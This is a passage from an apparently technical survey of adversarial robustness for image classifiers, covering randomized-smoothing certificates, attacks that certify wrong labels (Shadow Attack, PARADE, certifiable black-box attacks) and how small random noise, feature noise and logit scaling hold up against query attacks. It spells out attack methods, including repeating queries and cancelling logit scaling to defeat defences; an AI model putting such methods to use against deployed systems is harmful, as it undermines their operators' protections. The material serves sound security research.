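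*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) combines denoising and classification in a single network. The network first learns to give an image similar internal representations at neighbouring noise levels, and then learns the labels. The ImageNet table also includes *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which chooses the noise level separately for each image. All figures are percentages of test images.

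| ImageNet classifier | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Gaussian noise (2019) | 67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Training on attacks (2019) | 67 | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 |
| One-step diffusion denoiser, 2025 rerun | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| Single denoising classifier (2025) | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Noise level chosen per image (2025) | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

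Except in the last row, each figure uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single classifier reaches all of them. Lei and colleagues report a larger advantage over the denoiser than the table shows, because they reran the denoiser with a smaller classifier and got only 41.4% at radius 1.0. They tested 500 images, so an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about four points either way. The differences between the leading methods at radii 0.5 and 1.0 are therefore too small to rank them. At larger radii, the single network is probably better.

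Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slower.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Gaussian noise (2019) | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Training on attacks (2019) | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| The same, with pre-training and extra images (2019) | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 |
| One-step diffusion denoiser, 2025 rerun | 69.9 | 55.0 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| Single denoising classifier (2025) | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |

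DIGN's reported accuracy under L2 attacks of length 0.5 is about 20 points above the best certified accuracies. Certificates often understate a model's robustness, so that gap alone doesn't prove that the attacks were too weak.

Some papers instead report the average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. A classifier that always answers "cat" has an unlimited radius on every picture of a cat, which outweighs its errors on other pictures. They also found that training methods that raised the average made networks consistently less robust on difficult images.

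### Noise that differs between images or pixels

A classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ labels more images correctly but can't certify large radii, while one with $\sigma=1$ can certify larger radii for fewer images. Sun and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by letting a second network choose the noise level for each image. But the proof requires the same noise level for the original and altered images, and an attacker might change the network's choice. They therefore smooth and certify the second network as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and the two certificates' chances of error add up to at most 0.1%.

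On CIFAR-10, this raised the time per certificate from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 with no fine-tuning did better than the adaptive classifier at every radius up to 1.5. The adaptive classifier did better only at radius 2.0, where it certified 17.0% of images and the fixed one certified none. The gains that Sun and colleagues highlight, including a 17% relative gain on ImageNet at radius 1.0, are over an earlier method that also varied the noise.

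*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) varies the noise between pixels. Using less noise on the pixels that matter most can increase agreement among the copies. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions with little noise, so the guaranteed L2 radius depends on the smallest $\sigma$ of any pixel. Giving one pixel half as much noise as the rest halves the radius unless agreement rises to compensate. The paper reports relative gains of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii, where few images have a certificate to begin with.

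### Cost, clean accuracy and L-infinity attacks

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, although a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Lei and colleagues' smaller network certifies an ImageNet image in 6 seconds with 10,000 copies. The slowest method in their comparison, which denoises in several steps and takes a vote on each copy, needed 52 minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. Its method passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network, so the certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is.

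Other certified networks avoid sampling by limiting how fast their outputs can change. If the gap between two scores changes by at most $K$ per unit of L2 distance, then a gap of $g$ guarantees a radius of $g/K$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes ten years of work on such networks, which give a certificate in a single pass without sampling error, but their accuracy is low. Hu and colleagues' network with two billion parameters certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0, less than half the figure for the best smoothed classifiers, and its clean accuracy is 41.0%. On CIFAR-10, their best network certifies 55.8% at radius 0.42, less than Salman and colleagues achieved with extra data at the larger radius of 0.5.

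Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because strong noise hides the details that distinguish one class from another. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers correctly classified 67% of clean images with $\sigma=0.25$ but only 44% with $\sigma=1$. Adding noise can also shrink the radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that when a class occupies a bounded or narrow region, the radius first grows with $\sigma$ and then falls to zero as more noisy copies land outside the region.

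The guarantee is weakest against L-infinity attacks. These can change all $d$ input values, so a certified L2 radius of $R$ gives an L-infinity radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, which requires an L2 radius of 0.435. The usual test limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and at 1.75 their best classifiers certified 25% of the images. On ImageNet, even 4/255 requires an L2 radius of 6.1, far larger than any in the table.

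Changing the noise distribution is unlikely to solve this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise that certifies a fixed L-infinity radius for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows as $\sqrt d$ in nearly all pixels. They conclude that as $d$ grows, the noise eventually hides the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) adds that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on $d$.

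Higher resolution doesn't have to make matters worse, however. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so the larger picture can tolerate four times the $\sigma$. If the extra pixels add no new detail, this exactly offsets the increase in $\sqrt d$. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument for L2. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, they derive an upper limit on the L2 radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. They split each image into two smaller ones and smooth them separately, which raises that limit by a factor of 2.8 if the halves are equal. The higher limit allows larger certificates, but only if the network classifies the noisy halves consistently.

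## Attacks that certify the wrong answer across a region

An attacker can make randomised smoothing certify a wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered CIFAR-10 images so that smoothed classifiers gave them wrong labels with larger average certified radii than clean images had. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier, a program that proves facts about a network, to find boxes of pixel values in which every image is adversarial. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, guaranteed that at least a chosen share of an attacker's noisy images would fool a model. Their guarantee is the most relevant to a defender who adds one draw of noise, but in tests against such a defender the guaranteed share was only 10%.

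### Large radii for wrong labels

Ghiasi and colleagues called their method the Shadow Attack. It averages the loss over noisy copies, as Expectation over Transformation does, but has no limit on L2 or L-infinity distortion. Instead, it uses penalties meant to keep the change inconspicuous. For a wrong class $t$, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{400}\sum_{j=1}^{400}\log p(x+\delta+\eta_j)_t+\lambda_c\,C(\delta)+\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)+\lambda_s\,D(\delta).$$

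- $C$ grows with the average change in each colour channel, which limits the overall shift in colour and brightness.
- $TV$, the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the perturbation smooth.
- $D$ grows with the differences between the changes to red, green and blue, so the perturbation mostly lightens or darkens the picture.

The attack repeats this search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. On ImageNet this would have required 999 searches per image, so Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten classes. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. A version limited to grey perturbations succeeded on 98.5%.

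| Dataset | Noise level $\sigma$ | Average radius, clean images | Average radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On ImageNet, attacked images had slightly larger radii on average than clean ones at $\sigma=0.25$, but about 38% smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, possibly because the attack tried only ten target classes. The results at higher noise don't fit Ghiasi and colleagues' statement that attacked images had the larger radii on average. On CIFAR-10, the attack also worked against Salman and colleagues' networks, which were trained on attacked images. At $\sigma=0.5$, the average radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.60 for clean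 ones.

None of these certificates is false, because the clean image lies outside the certified radius around the attacked image. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so the attacked image must be at least the sum of their radii away from the clean one. With the average radii for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, this minimum distance is 1.12, equivalent to a change of about 5 in every pixel value on the 0–255 scale, if spread evenly. For ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$, it is 0.61, or a change of about 0.4 in every pixel value. Ghiasi and colleagues describe their perturbations as large but report no L2 lengths, and they judge visibility from sample pictures rather than a test with viewers.

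Smooth perturbations are probably a good choice against this defence. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so it hides fine detail and leaves broad patches of light and dark mostly intact. A network trained on noisy images has to rely on those patches, and the Shadow Attack changes them.

The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, a training method whose networks certify L-infinity robustness without any noise. These networks compute how far each layer's values could move if every pixel value changed by up to a set limit, and issue a certificate if the label can't change. Averaged within each of four groups of CIFAR-10 networks, they gave between 28% and 46% of clean images the right label with a certificate. They gave between 33% and 50% of attacked images a wrong label with a certificate. (The paper's text puts the second figure at roughly 15% for the smaller limit of 2/255, but its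 table implies 46–50%.)

Sharad and colleagues take the Shadow Attack as a hint that certified robustness doesn't cover all realistic attacks. They also argue that certificates apply only to inputs from a test set, but a defender can compute one for any new image. That certificate doesn't show whether somebody has already altered the image.

### Boxes that contain only adversarial examples

Dimitrov and colleagues wanted a region in which the network gives every single image the wrong label, with no vote involved. Their method, PARADE, needs white-box access and works as follows:

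1. Run ordinary attacks on a clean image to collect 5,000 adversarial examples within an L-infinity limit, and fit a box around them. Some images in this box may still get the right label.
2. Give the box to the verifier, which follows it through the network layer by layer and replaces each curved or kinked function with straight-line bounds. The result is a linear function $a\cdot x+b$ that is never greater than the lead of the target class over its closest rival, for any $x$ in the box.
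3. Compute the lowest value of that function in the box, which is always at a corner. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, find a smaller box inside the current one. It should have the largest possible total width while reducing the shortfall to a set fraction of its current size.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller box.

Removing the whole shortfall at once would also give a valid box, but usually a smaller one than necessary. The verifier's bounds are loose for a large box and tighten as it shrinks, so shrinking it gradually preserves more of the region. For pixel changes, the fraction in step 4 starts at 99% and falls a little each round.

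The table compares PARADE with a simpler method that shrinks every side by the same amount. The last column gives the geometric mean of the number of options the box leaves for each pixel value, assuming these values are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

| Network | L-infinity limit | Boxes proved, simpler method | Boxes proved, PARADE | Median images per PARADE box | Options per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
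| MNIST, fully connected | 0.045 | 41 of 53 | 53 of 53 | $10^{121}$ | 1.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 | $10^{494}$ | 4.3 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 15 of 29 | 28 of 29 | $10^{137}$ | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.006 | 28 of 44 | 44 of 44 | $10^{486}$ | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 26 of 36 | 36 of 36 | $10^{573}$ | 1.5 |

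The boxes with $10^{573}$ images took about two minutes each. This size is equivalent to about 1.5 options for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, while the L-infinity limit of 0.008 allows about five. The boxes are uneven because maximising the total width tends to fix a few pixel values and leave most of the others free.

PARADE can also extend a box into a polyhedron. It starts from the box in step 1 and cuts pieces off with planes, moving each plane back far enough that it doesn't touch the proved box. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the polyhedra contain between $10^{573}$ and $10^{654}$ images.

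For rotations, scaling and similar changes, PARADE searches for a box of three or four parameters instead of thousands of pixel values. It proved that the network gives the wrong answer throughout 356 of 392 such regions, with average times between 6 and 25 minutes. A method that split each region into equal parts did so for 33. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the typical region covered more than $10^{599}$ images and took 23 minutes. The largest network had about 62,000 neurons, and Dimitrov and colleagues said verifiers could not yet handle networks for ImageNet.

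They also checked whether a high average can hide places where the attack fails. Using Expectation over Transformation, they found 24 regions of rotation, scaling and shear in which an average of 95.5% of sampled images were adversarial. They then tested a small box in the corner of each region nearest the clean image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 boxes, fewer than half of the images were adversarial, and in nine of those, none were. Such a box holds only 0.1% of a three-parameter region, so a defence that transforms images at random would rarely land in it, but a defender who could choose the transformation might find it.

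To test PARADE against randomised smoothing, Dimitrov and colleagues took the middle of each box, adjusted it to meet an L2 limit, and measured the certified radius of its wrong label. The individual attacks that PARADE started from had average radii only 16% to 48% as large. However, the researchers tested every attack at the noise level that gave PARADE its largest radii, and they compared PARADE only with attacks on the base network, not with Salman and colleagues' attack on the smoothed classifier. The middle of a proved box is clearly a better starting point than a typical PGD example, but it may be no better than an example optimised against the noise.

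### A guaranteed share of noisy samples

Hong and colleagues' attacker sees only the predicted label. The attack looks for a centre $x'$ such that

$$\mathbb{P}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x'+\eta)\neq y\right]\ge p.$$

This is a lower limit on the survival rate under noise that the attacker adds. To test a centre, the attacker submits 50 noisy copies, counts the wrong labels, and computes a lower bound on the true share of wrong labels, with the same 0.1% chance of error that Cohen and colleagues allow. The bound is cautious because there are so few copies. At least 14 of the 50 must get wrong labels for the bound to reach 10%, and it is only 87% when all 50 do.

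The attacker can find the first centre in two ways. The first is to move the image until a separate network, trained on ImageNet, shows a large change in its internal representation of the noisy copies. This search starts with an L-infinity limit of 3/255 and raises it until a centre passes the test. The second is to try random images until one passes, then repeatedly halve the distance between it and the clean image.

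The first centre is usually further from the clean image than it needs to be. If the test gives a lower bound $\underline{p}$ that is above $p$, the attacker can move the centre by any $\delta$ with

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})-\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)$$

and keep the guarantee without further queries. The proof is the certified-radius argument with "any wrong label" in place of the most common label. With $\sigma=0.025$, $p=10\%$ and all 50 copies wrong, the centre can move by 0.060. The attacker moves it roughly towards the clean image, but turns away from any noisy copies that the model still labels correctly, so that the centre slides along the boundary rather than across it. The attacker then tests the new centre and moves again, until the bound has fallen to $p$ or the steps become very small.

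The theorem holds for a model of any structure, including a random one. It requires the model and any defence to behave the same way after the attack as during the queries, and it covers only fresh noise from the distribution the attacker tested. Each test has a 0.1% chance of error, so an attack that runs ten tests could give a false guarantee up to about 1% of the time.

### Results against random-noise preprocessing

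In Hong and colleagues' main tests, the attacker used $\sigma=0.025$ and $p=10\%$, and the defender added Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.02$ to every query. After finding a centre, the attacker can submit samples until one works. The table gives accuracy as a share of all 1,000 test images, for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Square and Bandit use the model's scores, while the other attacks use only its labels.

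| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Queries | L2 distortion | ImageNet accuracy | Queries | L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | – | – | 67.0% | – | – |
| Certifiable, separate network | 5.7% | 359 | 3.53 | 1.7% | 154 | 13.98 |
| Certifiable, random start | 0.0% | 473 | 4.94 | 0.0% | 603 | 32.16 |
| Square, L-infinity | 32.9% | 91 | 4.80 | 10.4% | 27 | 24.96 |
| Bandit, L-infinity | 36.1% | 116 | 4.68 | 6.7% | 10 | 25.26 |
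| HopSkipJump, L2 | 56.5% | 735 | 3.20 | 55.7% | 225 | 14.30 |
| Sign-OPT, L2 | 50.9% | 586 | 2.76 | 52.2% | 406 | 15.41 |

The defence reduced the average success rate of the ordinary attacks from 92% to 30% on CIFAR-10 and from 69% to 25% on ImageNet. With the defence in place, the certifiable attack averaged 93% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet. The version that uses a separate network succeeded far more often than HopSkipJump, with fewer queries and about the same distortion.

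The comparison gives the new attack an advantage, however. The separate network provides information that ordinary query attacks don't have, and on ImageNet that network had trained on the same kind of images as the target. Without the network, distortion on ImageNet more than doubled. Hong and colleagues also don't appear to have adapted the ordinary attacks to the noise, for example by repeating queries. None of the distortions is small. On CIFAR-10, 3.53 is 16 steps per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, twice the usual limit of 8.

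Blacklight, a detector that looks for series of similar queries, flagged none of the certifiable attack's queries but caught nearly all the ordinary attacks. A classifier trained to recognise noisy images detected 99% of the attack's images at $\sigma=0.5$ but fewer than 1% at $\sigma=0.025$.

In separate tests without noise preprocessing, Hong and colleagues raised the guaranteed share to 90%. They could guarantee this for 94% of CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma=0.1$ and 90% at $\sigma=0.5$. But at $\sigma=0.5$ the average centre was 0.43 from the clean image, while its noisy samples were 19.4 away. Most of the errors came from the noise alone, which the network had never been trained on.

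Training the network on noise made the attack harder. With $\sigma=0.25$ for both attacker and defender, the average distance from the clean image to the region's centre rose from 2.34 to 11.84, although the 90% guarantee still covered 87.2% of images. This coverage doesn't imply, as Hong and colleagues conclude, that smoothing at this noise level can certify at most 12.8% of images, because the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at $\sigma=0.25$ is about 0.95, far less than 11.84.

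### How each guarantee applies to one noisy copy

| Guarantee | What the proof covers | What it implies for one noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| PARADE | Every image in a box or polyhedron | A wrong label if the copy stays inside |
| Shadow Attack | The vote at every image in an L2 ball of radius $R$ | A wrong label with probability at least $\Phi(R/\sigma)$, at the classifier's own noise level |
| Certifiable attack | A share of random draws around a centre | A wrong label with probability at least $p$, for the noise in the attacker's tests |

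PARADE's proof covers the most demanding case, but it applies to almost none of the inputs that Gaussian noise produces. Suppose a CIFAR-10 box allowed every pixel value to move by 0.008 in either direction, which is more than any of the proved boxes allow. With noise of $\sigma=0.02$, each value would stay within its range 31% of the time, and all 3,072 would stay within range together less than once in $10^{1500}$ draws. Noisy copies that fall outside the box may well keep the wrong label, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

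The Shadow Attack's certificate also indicates how well the attack survives random input noise. A radius of 0.65 at $\sigma=0.5$ means that at least 90% of the noisy copies get the wrong label, so a defender who classifies a single copy at that noise level would usually be wrong. The certifiable attack gives this probability directly, and the probability accounts for the defender's noise if the attacker sends the test queries through the defended system.

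If the defender's noise differs from the noise in the proof, the guarantee no longer applies. When the attacker adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_a$ and the defender adds more with $\sigma_d$, the total noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_d^2}$. In 3,072 dimensions, even an increase from 0.025 to 0.032 produces a set of noisy images that hardly overlaps with the original set. Nearly all noise vectors at 0.025 have lengths between 1.33 and 1.44, and nearly all those at 0.032 have lengths between 1.71 and 1.84. A network could therefore in principle mislabel 90% of one set and almost none of the other.

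Real boundaries are more regular than that. If the boundary is flat and the attacker tested the centre at $\sigma_a=0.025$ with no defence, the share of wrong labels would change as follows.

| Defender's added noise | Samples that were wrong 90% of the time | Samples that were wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 38% |

Extra noise moves both shares towards 50%. In the right-hand column, the centre is still on the correct side of the boundary, and the attack relies on noise to carry some samples across. This may explain why, in tests with the 10% threshold, the defender's noise slightly helped Hong and colleagues' attack, reducing its average distortion by 4.2% and its queries by 2.1%. An attacker who needs most samples to work would have to place the centre further past the boundary, and would have to retest it if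 the defender later changed the noise level.

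## Attackers who cannot see inside the model

Small random noise protects best against an attacker who can only send images to a model and read its answers. This attacker must learn from tiny differences between answers, and noise that barely affects the model's accuracy can hide those differences. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), such noise cut the average success rate of six query attacks on an ImageNet network from 88% to 10% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Noise gave much less protection in later tests with stronger attacks and larger distortion limits, where the best attack succeeded about 90% of the time with 10,000 queries per image.

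### Learning from scores and from labels

Score-based attacks, which use the model's scores, fall into two families. The first, which includes NES, estimates the gradient from small changes to the image, as *ZOO* does, but makes those changes in random directions. The second searches at random. Square Attack, for example, changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it lowers the true class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class.

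A label-only attacker learns less from each query, because most small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the model mislabels and uses binary search to find the decision boundary between it and the clean image. It then queries many points around that spot, uses their labels to estimate the boundary's orientation, and moves along the boundary towards the clean image.

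### Why weak noise hides small differences

Let $f$ be the lead of the true class over its closest rival, which the attacker wants to reduce. The attacker compares the current image $x$ with a copy moved by $\mu u$, where $u$ is a random direction with standard normal entries and $\mu$ sets the size of the probe. If the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each query, the attacker observes

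$$f(x+\mu u+\sigma v_1)-f(x+\sigma v_2)\approx \mu\,\nabla f\cdot u+\sigma\,\nabla f\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

The first term on the right is the signal, with a typical size of $\mu\lVert\nabla f\rVert$. The second is noise, with a typical size of $\sqrt2\,\sigma\lVert\nabla f\rVert$. The gradient cancels, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}.$$

Byun and colleagues found that noise of $\sigma=0.01$ changed the lead on clean CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of 0.04, where probabilities run from 0 to 1. This is too small to change a confident classifier's label, since its lead is far larger. But if the model is locally linear, a probe of $\mu=0.001$ changes the lead by only about 0.004, while the noise in the difference between two queries is about 0.057. At that ratio of 0.07, the attacker would judge correctly whether the probe helped only 52% of the time.

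| Probe size $\mu$, with $\sigma=0.01$ | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of judging the direction correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 91% |

The attacker's easiest response is therefore to use a larger probe. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when the probe and the noise were both 0.01. But larger probes can also make the attack less effective, because the model is not linear over long distances. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5% to 23%.

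Noise hinders label-only attacks for a different reason. These attacks make most of their queries close to the decision boundary, where even very weak noise can change the label. In Byun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, noise of $\sigma=0.01$ changed the label on about 25% of the attackers' queries but on only 2.1% of clean images. With noise a tenth as strong, the figures were 22% and 0.2%.

A majority vote over noisy copies largely removes this obstacle because, as Qin and colleagues point out, the defender then averages out the noise for the attacker. The small-noise defences avoid this by classifying only one noisy copy per query, which also adds almost no computation.

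### How much small input noise protects

Byun and colleagues attacked 250 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, with an L2 limit of 5.0 (3.3 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale) and up to 20,000 queries per picture. Noise of $\sigma=0.01$ lowered the network's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 75.5%. It cut the success rate of HopSkipJump from 99.6% to 8.4% and that of Bandit, a score-based attack that estimates gradients, from 98.4% to 16.4%.

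*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) did not replicate the Bandit result well. It used the same noise level, network design and L2 limit, but only 10,000 queries. Bandit succeeded on 74% of images, and another gradient-estimating attack succeeded on 96%. The attacks' settings probably explain most of the difference.

Qin and colleagues tuned the probe size and the number of repeated queries for each attack. Their L-infinity limit of 0.05 was also much looser, since it allows an L2 distortion of up to 19 on a 224 × 224 picture. The table shows how often Square Attack, usually the strongest attack, succeeded within 10,000 queries.

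| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 98% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 88% | 73.0% | 90% |
| Noise of 0.05, network fine-tuned on noise | 92.4% | 62% | 71.2% | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 50% | 61.6% | 84% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 27% | 58.2% | 61% |

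Noise alone hardly slowed the best attack on ImageNet. It protected an adversarially trained network more, probably because such a network tolerates stronger noise and its adversarial examples are further from the original inputs. The attacker therefore has to take more steps using unreliable information.

### Noise inside the network

A defender can also add the noise to a hidden layer. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the signal-to-noise ratio then becomes

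$$\frac{\mu\,\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert}{\sqrt2\,\sigma\,\lVert\nabla_h f\rVert},$$

where $\nabla_h f$ is the gradient with respect to the hidden features $h$. The gradients no longer cancel, so the choice of layer matters. A good layer is one where noise disturbs the attacker's comparisons a lot for each percentage point of clean accuracy it costs. In the networks they studied, this trade-off was better at deeper layers than at the input.

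They compared the two kinds of noise at levels that reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. The figures below are accuracies under Square Attack with 10,000 queries, apparently calculated over all 1,000 test images.

| Network and data | Loss of clean accuracy | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ImageNet | about 1 point | 6.9% | 21.6% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | about 2 points | 17.8% | 22.2% |
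| ResNet50, ImageNet | about 1 point | 39.5% | 36.0% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | about 2 points | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | about 2 points | 27.1% | 58.4% |

Feature noise was clearly better than input noise for VGG19 and about equal for ResNet50. But against SignFlip, a label-only attack, it did worse on both networks. On the CIFAR-10 version of VGG19, accuracy was 76.5% with feature noise and 86.0% with input noise.

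Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's average output on the finished example is wrong. This is stricter than stopping at the first wrong answer, which might come from a single unlucky draw of the noise.

### Repeating the query

An attacker can send each image $k$ times and average the scores, which shrinks the error by a factor of $\sqrt k$ but multiplies the number of queries by $k$. In the CIFAR-10 example with $\mu=0.001$, the noise of 0.057 falls to the size of the signal only after 200 repeats, so testing one direction takes 400 queries.

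Byun and colleagues argue that averaging also has a more basic flaw, because the average output under noise differs from the output without noise. Their example is $F(x)=\lVert x\rVert^2$, whose average under noise is too high by $d\sigma^2$. But that error is the same at every $x$, so it cancels when the attacker compares two points. The attacker also does not need the noiseless output, since people use the noisy model.

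Repeating queries helps some attacks more than others. For an attack that estimates gradients, the mean squared error from one pair of queries is proportional to $1+2\sigma^2/\mu^2$. Repeating the pair $k$ times reduces only the second term, while trying $k$ different directions divides the whole sum by $k$, so new directions are always at least as good as repeats. Random search has more to gain from a reliable reading because it must decide after each probe whether to keep the change. Without repeats, an attack that keeps the best score so far can also get stuck, because noise can produce a score so good that real improvements don't beat it.

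Qin and colleagues' results fit this account. They held the budget at 10,000 queries, with noise of 0.02, and measured the following success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no repeats | CIFAR-10, 10 repeats | ImageNet, no repeats | ImageNet, 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (estimates gradients) | 52% | 56% | 24% | 22% |
| Square (random search) | 70% | 88% | 65% | 83% |
| SignHunter (flips signs and keeps improvements) | 63% | 81% | 47% | 57% |

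Repeats also made feature noise a weaker defence. With ten repeats and the same 10,000 queries, Square Attack cut the accuracy of Nguyen and colleagues' VGG19 on CIFAR-10 from 58.4% to 23.1% under feature noise, and from 27.1% to 3.2% under input noise.

Label-only attackers can take a majority vote over repeats, but they need many more queries. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.01$, Byun and colleagues found that HopSkipJump succeeded 31.0% of the time with 200,000 single queries and 46.6% when it spent the same budget on votes of 20. At 10,000 queries, votes of five made it slightly worse. (Hong and colleagues' certifiable attack, by contrast, treats the noise as part of what it is trying to fool.)

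### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues leave the image alone and multiply all the logits by a random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. The largest logit stays the largest, so the label never changes and clean accuracy is unaffected. The ratio between two classes' probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m,$$

which makes the model look much more or less confident than it is. They drew $m$ uniformly between 0.5 and an upper limit of 10, 100 or 1,000.

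The next table shows how often Square Attack succeeded against this and three other random defences, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. In the first three result columns, the attack could take up to 1,000 steps, so its query budget grows with the number of repeats. In the last column, which is based on a separate sample of images, the attack used its whole budget on single queries.

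| Defence | No repeats, 1,000 queries | 5 repeats, 5,000 queries | 10 repeats, 10,000 queries | No repeats, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Noise added to the logits | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 66.2% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 70.9% |
| Logit scaling, up to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 59.9% |
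| Logit scaling, up to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 43.1% |

Dashtbani and colleagues summarise the averaged attack as reaching almost 80% against input noise and 70% against the other two kinds. The last column suggests that most of the attack's effectiveness came from the larger budget, since single queries were about as effective as repeats. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding for white-box attacks, but not with the large gains from repeats that the 2021 and 2023 studies measured.

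With 25 repeats, the success rate rose to 95–97% against input noise, 85–87% against noise in the logits or features, and 62–76% against logit scaling. The query limit for these runs is uncertain. All runs were supposedly limited to 10,000 queries, but the paper says this allows 500 steps at 100 repeats, when it would allow only 100 steps.

Logit scaling has a weakness that averaging doesn't exploit. A single random number multiplies every logit, so an attacker can cancel it by dividing one gap between logits by another:

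$$\frac{m f(x)_y-m f(x)_j}{m f(x)_y-m f(x)_k}=\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{f(x)_y-f(x)_k}.$$

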